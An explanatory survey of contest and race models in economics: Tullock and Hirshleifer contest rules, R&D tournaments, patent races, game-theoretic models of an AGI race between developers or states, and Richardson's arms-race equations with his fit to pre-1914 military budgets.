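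Under this rule, peace can be stable. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is 100 and k is 0.04. Starting from peace, the first unit of spending costs 1 and raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is also worth 1. Every further unit adds less, so neither side gains by starting a fight. With a prize of 200, the first unit would be worth 2 and still cost 1, so peace would break down.

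In a second example, side A values the prize at 400 and side B values it at 100. The table compares Hirshleifer's solution with the equilibrium under Tullock's rule when R equals 1.

| | A spends | B spends | B's chance of winning | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tullock's ratio rule** | 64 | 16 | 20% | 256 | 4 |
| **Difference rule** | 65.8 | 0 | 6.7% | 307.4 | 6.7 |

A spends nearly the same in both cases. B keeps spending under the ratio rule but spends nothing under the difference rule, where it does better by accepting a small chance of winning without spending. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, extend the difference rule to any number of players who value the prize differently. They find that when luck has a large or moderate effect on the outcome, at most one player spends anything.

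Skaperdas (1996) approached the choice between the rules through axioms, general properties that a modeller may want a contest to have. One axiom is that the relative chances of any two players depend only on those two players' efforts. Jia and colleagues explain that adding a second requirement, that chances stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number, leads to the ratio rule. If chances must instead stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's effort, the result is the logistic form of the difference rule, also called the logit rule.

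Suppose one laboratory spends 20 and another 10, and then both raise their budgets by 1,000. Under the ratio rule with R equal to 1, the first laboratory's chance of winning falls from 67 per cent to 50.2 per cent. Under the difference rule with k equal to 0.04, it stays at 60 per cent. Which rule is more realistic depends on whether a lead of 10 matters as much when both budgets are more than 50 times as large.

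Hirshleifer associates the ratio rule with battles on open ground between well-informed sides, and the difference rule with wars in which the loser has places of refuge and the winner gets tired or distracted. The choice of rule has a large effect on the result of a racing model. If two developers compete once under Tullock's ratio rule, mutual restraint cannot be an equilibrium, whatever else the modeller assumes about them.

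### R&D tournaments

A patent race lasts until somebody succeeds, whereas an R&D tournament ends at a deadline and the best entry wins even if it is not very good. The sponsor, such as a government that wants a new design, therefore knows when the competition will end but not how good the winning entry will be.

Tournament theory began with the workplace. Lazear and Rosen (1981) studied workers who compete for a reward for the best performance, where performance is effort plus luck. If luck follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the workers' efforts, according to a formula called the probit rule. A slightly different distribution of luck gives Hirshleifer's logistic rule.

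Taylor (1995) applied the idea to research. In Taylor's model, each firm can pay a fixed cost per period for one random draw from a range of possible innovations, and at the deadline it submits its best draw to the sponsor. Each firm keeps drawing until it has an innovation good enough that another draw is not worth the cost. Taylor proved that a sponsor can get an efficient amount of research by limiting the number of competitors and charging each an entry fee.

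Fullerton and McAfee (1999) considered tournaments among firms whose research costs differ. The sponsor would like to admit the most capable firms but may not know which they are. They showed that the sponsor can find these firms by auctioning places in the tournament and making every bidder pay its bid, even if it doesn't get a place. They also found that two is the best number of contestants, because each additional one weakens the others' incentive to work.

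The link with Tullock's rule is clearest when firms choose their number of draws in advance. If all the draws come from the same distribution, each draw is equally likely to be the best. A firm that makes three draws against a rival's one therefore has a three in four chance of winning. This is Tullock's rule with R equal to 1, as in the raffle.

### When the three models are the same game

Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, established the conditions under which a tournament or a patent race is the same game as a Tullock contest, meaning that each player's expected payoff is the same function of everyone's efforts. The equilibrium efforts and payoffs are therefore also the same.

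Jia and colleagues set out the conditions under which the tournament is a Tullock contest with R equal to 1 and a prize that rises with total effort. Firms decide at the same time how many draws to make, and they can make only whole draws. The winner's prize is the value of its own design, so on average it grows as the firms together make more draws, though at a decreasing rate. For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of four draws is worth 0.8 on average and the best of eight 0.89. Baye and Hoppe show that a suitable change to the distribution of values can also make the prize fixed.

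Baye and Hoppe's result applies only to Loury's type of patent race, in which firms do all their spending at the start. It requires the discount rate r to approach zero and each firm's hazard rate to equal x^R, where x is the firm's spending and R is no greater than 1. It also limits the prize to n²/(n−1) for n firms, which is 4 for two firms. This limit keeps each firm's equilibrium spending at or below 1, and so its hazard rate within the range from 0 to 1 that Baye and Hoppe allow. Loury's formula works without this limit.

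The discount rate, r, acts like another rival in Loury's formula. Jia and colleagues interpret a constant of this kind as a contestant, Nature, whose effort never changes. If Nature wins, the contest is a draw and nobody gets the prize. When r is small compared with the firms' hazard rates, Nature rarely wins and the patent race is close to an ordinary Tullock contest.

We can check how close using the earlier patent-race example, which had a prize of 100, a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rate of one-tenth of the square root of spending. The square root corresponds to R = 0.5.

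| Number of firms | Loury's patent race: each firm spends | Tullock contest: each firm spends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | almost nothing |
| 2 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 8.0 |

The contest is a good substitute for the race only with two or more firms. A lone contestant wins however little it spends, whereas a lone firm in Loury's model still spends to get the discovery sooner. Anyone who uses a Tullock contest to study a merger of all the developers, or a single international project, will therefore underestimate how fast it would work. The equivalence also doesn't cover Lee and Wilde's race, in which firms pay for research only until one of them wins.

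Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2012), in *Strategically Equivalent Contests*, use a looser standard than Baye and Hoppe. They count two contests as equivalent if each player responds to its rival's effort in the same way, even if the payoffs differ. Suppose each firm's research spending also benefits its rival by half the amount spent, whoever wins. In a two-player contest for 100 with R equal to 1, both firms still spend 25, because neither can affect what it receives from the other, but each firm's expected payoff is 37.5 instead of 25. If the spending instead harmed the rival by the same amount, both would still spend 25, but their expected payoffs would be only 12.5 each. Identical behaviour in two contests is therefore not evidence that the players do equally well in both.

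### An AGI race as a contest

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, brought contest theory into AI race modelling. They cite Tullock and later work on contests, and present their model as an extension of the Oxford one. The Oxford model predicted less danger with fewer teams, and Naudé and Dimitri wanted to know how a government could influence the number of teams. They call their model an all-pay contest because every team pays for its research. Unlike in an all-pay auction, the team that invests most can still lose.

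Two teams compete for an AGI whose value they set at 1. If team i invests xᵢ and its rival invests xⱼ, team i succeeds with probability:

aᵢ·xᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)

The number aᵢ is the highest chance of success the team's technology allows, however much it invests. The number bᵢ measures how hard the research is, so a team may fail even without a rival. Without these two additions, the formula is Tullock's rule with R equal to 1. Each unit of investment costs the team cᵢ.

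The teams' goal is unusual for an economic model. Each one maximizes its chance of winning, not its profit, subject to the condition that it expects at least to break even. It breaks even as long as aᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ) is at least cᵢ, which means that the two teams' total investment must not exceed:

ρᵢ = aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ

Naudé and Dimitri call ρᵢ the team's competition coefficient. The team with the higher coefficient keeps investing until total investment reaches its limit. That total exceeds the other team's limit, so the other team would lose money on any investment and stays out.

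For example, if both teams have a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, and a unit of investment costs 0.20 for team 1 and 0.25 for team 2, their coefficients are 1.5 and 1.1. Team 1 invests 1.5 and succeeds with probability 0.4 × 1.5/2, or 30 per cent. Its investment costs 0.3, which equals its expected winnings. Team 2 invests nothing, although its unit cost is only a quarter higher.

With more than two teams, only those tied for the highest coefficient can take part, and they can divide the investment among themselves in any way. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams in an AGI race will probably never be very large, citing the dominance of Amazon, IBM and Google in US patent applications for machine learning. But applications for patents on narrow AI are a poor guide to who is trying to build AGI. The model's prediction is also more extreme than their conclusion, because only one team takes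 part unless several tie exactly for the highest coefficient.

The prediction depends heavily on the teams' goals. Naudé and Dimitri also solve the case in which the stronger team maximizes profit while the weaker one still maximizes its chance of winning. The table shows both of their solutions for the example, along with the case in which both teams maximize profit.

| | Team 1 invests | Team 2 invests | Team 1 succeeds | Team 2 succeeds |
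|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both maximize their chance of winning** | 1.50 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| **Team 1 maximizes profit, team 2 its chance of winning** | 0.32 | 0.78 | 8% | 19.5% |
| **Both maximize profit** | 0.47 | 0.28 | 15% | 9% |

A team that wants profit invests less, which leaves room for a weaker rival. In the second row, the weaker team is more than twice as likely to build AGI as the stronger one, because it is willing to spend everything it expects to win. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite effect of goals on entry, but the formal result agrees with the table.) A government would therefore need to know developers' goals as well as their capabilities to predict how many will compete.

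Naudé and Dimitri next add an intermediate prize, which both teams can win, for an advanced AI that falls short of AGI. If the prize is worth α and a team's highest chance of obtaining only this result is d, the team behaves as if its a had risen to a + αd. If α is 0.2 and d is 0.5, Team 1's coefficient rises from 1.5 to 2, so it invests a third more. Its chance of building AGI rises from 30 to 32 per cent, and it has a 40 per cent chance of the lesser result. The possibility of partial success makes the research less risky, so Naudé and Dimitri conclude that commercially useful steps towards AGI make public control more urgent.

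Naudé and Dimitri dismiss a ban on AGI research as infeasible and propose four other policies. The first is for governments to offer an intermediate prize. They argue that this would raise the investment needed to compete, and so reduce the number of teams or get the remaining ones to invest more in a friendly AGI. In their model, however, the prize makes AGI more likely without making it friendlier, and it can start a race. In the example, if a unit of investment cost 0.9, no team would enter without the prize, but one would enter with it.

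The proposal makes more sense together with the second policy, public procurement. A government that pays for the research can set conditions, such as limits on an AGI's autonomy or a preference for systems that assist workers over ones that replace them. It can also have firms collaborate, as in the European Union's "innovation partnership" for public purchasing. Naudé and Dimitri see AGI as a public good that one successful effort could supply to the whole world, and they want a coalition of governments to lead that effort. They accept that this comes close to nationalizing AGI.

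The third policy is a tax on the winner that rises with the unfriendliness of its AGI. A tax at rate t lowers a team's coefficient to (1−t)a/c − b. In the example, a tax of 50 per cent cuts team 1's investment from 1.5 to 0.5 and its chance of success from 30 to 20 per cent, and a tax of 75 per cent stops the research. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that taxing AI would eventually require international coordination, because firms can move profits to tax havens. The tax may also be hard to collect, because it falls due only after a team has built what Naudé and Dimitri describe as a potentially world-dominating technology, when the government may no longer be able to enforce it. Their fourth proposal is to revise patent law to deal with inventions made by AI.

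The model's largest omission is that teams choose how much to invest but not how careful to be. A tax on unfriendly AGI can therefore make them invest less, but it cannot make them build a friendlier one. The claim that fewer teams would mean less danger comes from the Oxford model, and the contest neither tests nor explains it. Teams also decide only once, without seeing their rivals' progress. Losers receive 0 and the winner receives 1 before tax, whether the winner's AGI cures diseases or kills everyone, so no team in the model has a reason to hold back out of fear for itself.

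## Leaders and laggards: how the gap between rivals changes effort

When racers can watch each other's progress, unlike in Loury's patent race or Tullock's contest, a side that falls behind may cut its effort, which lets the leader relax. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Its strength depends largely on whether the laggard can still overtake the leader.

A firm might also try to scare off its rival by vowing to race to the end no matter what. The rival has no reason to believe this if the firm would lose money by keeping its word. Game theorists exclude such empty threats by looking for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player's plan remains its best choice from every position the game could reach. In a race with a limited number of moves, they can find one by backward induction, solving the final moves first and working back to the start.

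### A short race solved backwards

*Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) describes a race between two players, A and B, who take turns. Each turn, a player can stay put at no cost, advance one step at a cost of 1, or advance two steps at a cost of 4. The first to reach the finish wins a prize worth, say, 6.5. If both players stay put on successive turns, the race ends without a winner.

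A player who has the turn and is at most two steps from the finish can win immediately. If A is two steps away and B is three, A will finish on its next turn even if B advances two steps, so B does not move. A then takes two single steps, which cost 2 in total, instead of one double step, which costs 4.

If both are three steps away and A moves first, A needs only a single step to reach the position just described. B gives up, and A wins at a total cost of 3. If both are four steps away, A has to begin with a double step, because if A took a single step, B could take a double step and be two steps from the finish while A was still three away.

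From most starting positions, the winner moves at the pace it would choose alone. It hurries only if the players start at similar distances from the finish, and then only on its first move. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found the same pattern in the more general model behind Osborne's example. In their model, a player can force a rival to quit even when it is further from the finish, if it values the prize more, is more patient or makes progress at lower cost.

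The winner may also need money that it never spends. When both players start three steps away, B gives up because A would answer any challenge with a double step, which would bring A's costs to 5. If A could never spend more than 3, it could not respond this way, and B would win.

### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a tiny lead can have the same effect when the date of discovery is random. In its first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research, and no firm can work faster than another. A firm that starts late may still make the discovery first by luck, but it can never overtake the leader in experience.

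Suppose research costs 4 a year, the prize is 10, and there is no discounting. A firm needs a year of preparation before it can make the discovery, and after that its hazard rate is 1 per year. A firm working alone expects to spend 8 and make a profit of 2. If two firms start together and both persist, each expects to lose 1.

If firm A starts a day before firm B, B quits at once, even though it would have a 49.9 per cent chance of winning if both persisted. After about three months, A would have so little preparation left to pay for that it would profit from continuing even against a persistent rival. B, a day behind, would still expect a small loss at that point and would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so B quits before spending anything. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

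The result holds only if the race is profitable for one firm but not for two. If both could expect a profit, B would stay in the race no matter how far behind it was.

### How a laggard can leapfrog

Competition returns if the follower has some chance of becoming the leader. Research with several stages can give it that chance. Suppose a firm needs a preliminary breakthrough before it can work on the final invention. At either stage, success takes another year on average, however long the firm has already been trying. Research costs 5 a year in the first stage and 4 a year in the second, and the prize is still 10.

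A firm alone in the second stage expects a profit of 6, while two firms in that stage would each expect 3. Once one firm makes the preliminary breakthrough, the other quits, because it would have to spend 5 on average to reach a position worth at most 3. Until then both compete, since each has an even chance of gaining the profit of 6 and expects to spend 2.5. If both persisted to the end, each would expect to lose 0.75, so this race too can profitably support only one firm. But neither firm drops out until one makes the breakthrough, and the firm that started later may make it first.

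Leapfrogging is also possible when progress is hidden for a while. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms move at the same time and see each other's progress only after each round. A firm can advance one step, sprint two steps at more than twice the cost, or quit. If both reach the finish in the same round, the one that has gone further wins, with ties broken at random. The table shows what their solution gives for a prize of 10, with a cost of 1 for a single step and 3 for a sprint.

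| Steps left | What A does | What B does | Expected spending by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A has 1, B has 1** | Sprints | Sprints | 6 |
| **A has 1, B has 2** | Sprints 40% of the time, otherwise takes one step | Sprints 40% of the time, otherwise quits | 3 |
| **A has 1, B has 3** | Takes one step | Quits | 1 |

In the middle row, both firms have to be unpredictable. If A knew that B would quit, A would take a single step, and B could then catch up by sprinting. If A knew that B would sprint, A would sprint too, and B would waste its money.

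When the delay before firms see each other's progress is shorter, a smaller lead is enough to make a follower quit. Better information about rivals therefore makes this race less intense. In the one-round AI model of 2013, however, knowing rivals' capabilities can make teams less careful. Fudenberg and colleagues caution that a follower could expect a profit if discovery were uncertain enough and the delay long enough. *Preemption Games with Private Information* studies firms that keep their progress secret and finds that stronger patent rights do not necessarily make them disclose more.

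### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) combined random progress with rivals who respond to each other. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Vickers compares a model of this kind to a tug-of-war because the first player to get a set number of stages ahead wins the prize.

We can reproduce the pattern in a race where each round is a Tullock contest with a decisiveness of 1 and the first player to get two rounds ahead wins a prize of 100.

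| Position | Leader spends in the next round | Follower spends in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| **Level** | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| **One round apart** | 12.3 | 2.8 |

When the players are level, both try hard because the winner of the next round moves to a position worth 72.5 and the loser to one worth 0.6. A follower who wins the next round only draws level, a position worth 18.6 because both players must then compete hard again. The follower therefore makes little effort, and the leader can win four rounds in five with less effort than when the players were level.

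*Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) reports a similar result for a two-stage patent race, in which the leader does more research than the follower and both speed up if the follower catches up. *Racing Under Uncertainty* extends the 1987 model to players with different characteristics and again finds a discouragement effect in some cases.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), participants made the most effort when tied, less when ahead, and the least when behind. An earlier experiment, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the 1987 model and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close. The race also did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened, so people may give up less readily than the theory predicts.

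### Does the incumbent or the entrant race harder?

Rivals can be unequal before a race begins if one of them already dominates the market. In the earlier example of a monopolist facing a newcomer, the monopolist stood to lose 6 a year, while the newcomer stood to gain only 4. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) treat such a race as an auction, which the monopolist wins by bidding the equivalent of 4 a year. The same result holds whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors would earn together.

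A different incentive favours the entrant. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) traces it to Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist's new product replaces profits it already earns. Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982; journal version 1983) put this incentive into a patent race with a random date of discovery. The incumbent earns its old profits until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than the entrant.

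Suppose the invention is so good that whoever makes it gets the whole market, which has a present value of 100. The incumbent currently earns 5 a year, the discount rate is 0.1, and a hazard rate of h costs 500h² a year. In equilibrium, the incumbent chooses a hazard rate of 0.062 and the entrant 0.080, so the entrant is first 56.5 per cent of the time. If the invention is smaller, so that the two would share the market if the entrant won, the incumbent may race harder than the entrant to protect its monopoly.

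Vickers shows that the two models differ in more than uncertainty. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, only the winner pays, which has the same result as letting the incumbent commit its budget first, whereas Reinganum's firms choose at the same time. Gilbert and Newbery later built an example without uncertainty in which simultaneous choices make the entrant the more likely winner. An incumbent that could commit first might also keep the entrant out of an uncertain race.

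The incumbent's advantage also depends on the number of routes into the market. If either of two patents would let the newcomer in, the incumbent has to win both to keep the newcomer out. That costs 8 a year to prevent a loss of 6, so the incumbent does better to let the newcomer enter.

### When a laggard deploys a risky technology

In these patent races, a follower can spend more or quit. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), also lets the follower deploy a technology before it is safe. Evolutionary models of AI races also run over many rounds, but they replace deliberate choices with selection.

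Two states compete for a strategic advantage from a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. Both states see these levels, then choose at the same time whether to wait or deploy and, if they deploy, how capable a version to use. A more capable version is more likely to win. Deploying the most capable version a state can build carries a higher risk of a shared disaster than deploying one a level below. At level 3, the technology works perfectly and is completely safe.

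The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster. Enmity, e, lies between 0 and 1, so even a very hostile state would rather lose than cause a disaster.

A simplified version of the laggard's decision shows why enmity matters. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys, the attempt ends the race with probability p, which includes a probability d of disaster. Success saves it a loss of e, and disaster costs it an extra 1 − e. Deploying is therefore worthwhile if e(p − d) is greater than (1 − e)d, which simplifies to:

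e·p > d

A state that has caught up can deploy an equally capable version at a lower risk, d₁, but it has an even chance of winning if both states wait. It therefore has only half as much to gain from deploying, and the condition becomes e·p/2 > d₁. The table uses p = 30 per cent, d = 11 per cent and d₁ = 1 per cent.

| Enmity | State that is behind | State that has caught up |
|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | Waits | Waits |
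| **0.3** | Waits | Deploys, with a 1% risk of disaster |
| **0.6** | Deploys, with an 11% risk of disaster | Deploys, with a 1% risk of disaster |

When the laggard catches up, the race becomes more dangerous at an enmity of 0.3 but safer at 0.6. The laggard's technology also has to be good enough to offer a reasonable chance of success. If p were only 15 per cent, a laggard with an enmity of 0.6 would wait.

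Stafford and colleagues prove a similar division in the full model, provided the safer version is safe enough and the riskier one carries an intermediate risk. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a highly hostile and fairly capable laggard "is willing to cut corners to gamble for advantage". The leader may respond by taking more risk itself to win before the laggard causes a disaster. These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium for each set of assumptions, so states that fail to coordinate on it could face a higher risk.

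Safety research can make disaster more likely in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys its most capable versions if each attempt carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent. If research lowers that risk to just below 17 per cent, both states deploy those versions at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further safety improvements then reduce that overall chance. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until the results would make powerful versions much safer.

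### Sharing knowledge to keep a laggard out

A leader might instead give the laggard a reason to stop. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two states whose research brings immediate benefits and may eventually produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes their strategic situation. Nobody knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take. Research by either state can also cause accidents that harm both.

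Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader gives it one older discovery for every new one the leader makes, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both resume racing. Money would work less well. A laggard could take a single large payment and resume its research, while a leader paying in instalments could stop once it was too far ahead to catch. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

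The size of the gap determines whether both sides want the bargain. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and one discovery in ten produces transformative AI. The winner then gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4.

| Leader's advantage | Laggard accepts | Leader accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
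| **1 discovery** | No | Yes | Race |
| **2 discoveries** | Yes | Yes | Sharing agreement |
| **3 or more** | Yes | No | Race |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of overtaking to give up. A leader three discoveries ahead will probably win anyway, so it prefers to keep its knowledge to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. High stakes make an agreement easier when the laggard is close behind, because the leader has more reason to fear losing.

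The Goldilocks effect also requires early AI advances to be valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research, but not so valuable that rivals race however large the gap between them. If the advances are worth too little, a large enough gap prevents the race, as in the older patent-race models.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology. They think this help contributed to restraint by countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, but acknowledge that alliances also mattered and that some scholars blame civilian aid for spreading weapons technology. Their model allows for imperfect monitoring but does not specify how negotiators would measure a "unit" of AI knowledge.

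### Why the predictions differ

The discouragement effect is consistent with the idea that a hostile laggard may take more risk, because the two concern different decisions. In the patent-race models, a laggard decides how much to spend. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, research progresses at a fixed rate and costs nothing, so the laggard cannot save money by quitting. It decides only when to deploy and how much risk to accept.

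Enmity alone would not make a discouraged firm keep competing. Suppose the winner in the sprinting example gained 5 and the loser lost 5, whether or not the loser had quit. The difference between winning and losing would still be 10, and a firm two steps behind would still quit because it could not catch up. The laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, has a risky shortcut that can win the race from behind, as a lucky breakthrough can for a follower in a patent race. Enmity makes the laggard willing to take the shortcut, because a very hostile state considers losing almost as bad as a disaster.

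A government therefore cannot rely on widening or narrowing the gap to make the race safer. Stafford and colleagues note that outsiders could in theory help a reckless laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They are wary of both and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never raises the minimum risk of disaster, whatever the gap.

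## Richardson's equations: arming in reaction to a rival's arms

In Richardson's model of an arms race, each state's arms rise or fall by a fixed rule. Unlike in a patent race or a contest, the states make no decisions and there is no prize.

Richardson, a Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) points out that the equations expressed a common view of how that war began. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when it broke out, later wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war".

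### The two equations

Let x be the arms of state A and y the arms of state B. Their rates of change are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first term, ky, is A's reaction, which makes A arm faster the more arms B has. The second, −ax, is the burden of A's own arms, which slows further arming because weapons are expensive to keep. The constant g is A's grievance against B, which makes A arm even when neither side has any weapons. A negative g means A is content. B's equation works the same way, with its own reaction l, burden b and grievance h. *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson, 1951) describes the motives as common to mankind, with only the numbers differing between nations.

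Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which requires x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b. On a graph these are two straight lines, and they cross at:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

Whether the states stay near this point depends on how strongly they react. Suppose B adds one unit of arms. A's line then rises by k/a, and B's response to that is (k/a) × (l/b). If this product is less than 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and arms return to the crossing point. The condition for stability is therefore:

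ab > kl

The differential equations give the same result. The distance from the crossing point is a sum of two terms proportional to e^(λt), one for each solution of λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both solutions are real, and they have sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both are negative and the distance shrinks. If ab is less than kl, one is positive and the distance grows.

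The table follows two pairs of states that start with no arms. All four states have a grievance of 10.

| Years | Each state's arms: reaction 1, burden 2 | Each state's arms: reaction 2, burden 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 190.9 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

In the middle column, ab is 4 and kl is 1, so each side's arms settle at 10. In the last column, ab is 1 and kl is 4, so the lines cross at −10 and arms grow without limit.

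Strong reactions can cause a race even between contented states. If the grievances in the last column were −10, the lines would cross at 10. Two states that started with 9 each would disarm completely, but two that started with 11 each would race. Richardson suspected that much of what people call aggression is defensiveness of this kind. Even after complete disarmament, two states with positive grievances would immediately begin to arm again.

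Smith notes that a third state can also destabilize a stable pair. Suppose each state has a reaction of 1 to every rival and a burden of 1.5. Two such states reach stable arms levels. With three, each state's combined reaction to its rivals is 2, which exceeds its burden, so all three race.

Richardson considered a version of his model in which each state reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that this version is always stable, because a state's own arms now reduce its wish for more. Richardson thought this kind of rivalry had some effect, but he rejected the version as a full description because arms races do occur.

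### Richardson's fit to spending before 1914

In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, Richardson (1938) tested the equations on the years before the First World War. For this test he redefined x as "threats minus co-operation", where co-operation includes trade, travel and correspondence, so x could now be negative. He used military budgets to measure threats and trade to measure co-operation.

Richardson treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. The two alliances were similar in size, so he gave them the same reaction k and the same burden a. Adding the two equations then gives:

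d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

If co-operation is constant, a graph of the yearly increase in the four countries' combined budget against the budget itself should be a straight line with slope k − a. The lecture notes reproduce Richardson's data and find a slope of about 0.73 per year. The last column below gives the increases this line predicts.

| Period | Average combined budget (£ million) | Increase (£ million) | Increase on the fitted line (£ million) |
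|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1910–11 | 209.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 1912–13 | 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

The positive slope means that reaction outweighed burden, so the race was unstable. The line reaches zero at a combined budget of about £195 million, which Richardson interpreted as the level of arms that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. The alliances spent slightly more in 1909, £199 million. With a slope of 0.73, the excess over £195 million doubles about every 11 months.

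The fit surprised Richardson. He concluded, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), that foreign politics then had "a rather machine-like quality". But the fit rests on only four points, and Germany alone accounts for more than half of the last increase. The slope also gives only the difference between k and a, so it cannot show that either alliance was reacting to the other. Smith points out that military spending may also grow exponentially because of a country's own arms industry, or because both sides are responding to a third country.

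### What later estimates found

Later researchers estimated the two equations separately to test whether each country's spending depended on its rival's. They had to decide whether to measure arms in money, as a share of national income or in weapons, which exchange rate to use, and how long to assume a country takes to respond. Smith warns that the results are sensitive to such choices. The equations may fit poorly because of how the data were measured, or fit well only because the researcher tried many specifications.

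Smith finds limited evidence overall for stable equations of Richardson's type. Some of the better evidence comes from India and Pakistan, whose military spending followed a fairly regular pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

Greece and Turkey have been a harder case for the model. *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Sola, Spagnolo and Smith, 2000) reports that intensive research had found little sign of a Richardson race there, and models the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country chooses high or low spending. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) finds a long-run relationship between the two countries' spending, but not the one Richardson's equations predict.

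One likely reason for these failures is that the numbers in the equations change over time. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, argue that there is little theoretical reason to expect constant reactions, and that most of the evidence also suggests reactions vary. Forecasting many years ahead by extending a fitted line therefore assumes a regularity that researchers have seldom found.

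### Do the states in the equations choose anything?

The main theoretical objection is that Richardson's states react automatically. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, notes that the states decide neither how much to arm nor whether to attack. Richardson partly accepted this, describing the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

Defenders reply that the same lines can describe states that do think. Suppose state A wants as many arms as B plus a margin of 10. Its loss from falling short is half the square of the shortfall, and the cost of its arms is half the square of x. One more unit of arms reduces the loss from the shortfall by y + 10 − x and costs x, so the net gain is:

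y − 2x + 10

This is the right-hand side of Richardson's equation in the stable example. If a state arms faster the more it would gain from another unit of arms, it follows the equation. A's line shows A's best response to any level of B's arms, and the point where the two lines cross, at 10 units each, is a Nash equilibrium.

Adding payoffs also makes the waste measurable. With 10 units each, each state has a total loss of 100. With no arms, each would lose only 50, but either could then cut its own loss to 25 by building 5 units. Richardson's equations predict the level of arms but not whether the states would prefer a lower one.

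Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, review a model in which each country divides its national output between consumption and weapons to maximize its welfare over time. If the countries are short-sighted, the equilibrium is stable, as it can be in Richardson's model, but its stability is in doubt if they use the level and growth of each other's arms to predict future levels.

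Fearon replaces Richardson's automatic rule with choices. In each period, two states decide whether to build a unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. When conquest is valuable enough and arms are cheap enough, both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If m is 1.5, they stop at 3 units each, because 4 units are not enough to defeat 3. If m is 1.1, they stop at 11 each. In Richardson's model, by contrast, states stop because of the burden of arms.

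### Arms races that end in deterrence

Whether arms levels are stable or growing does not by itself determine whether war breaks out. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) modeled a missile war between two nuclear states. They found that both arms races and disarmament races can lead to either peace or war, depending on how many weapons each side has at the beginning and end.

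As a simplified example, suppose that a state will not attack if at least 20 of its rival's missiles would survive to retaliate, and that an attacker would fire all its weapons at the rival's missiles.

| Missiles on each side | Missiles destroyed by each one fired | Survivors | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 15 | No |
| 60 | 0.5 | 30 | Yes |
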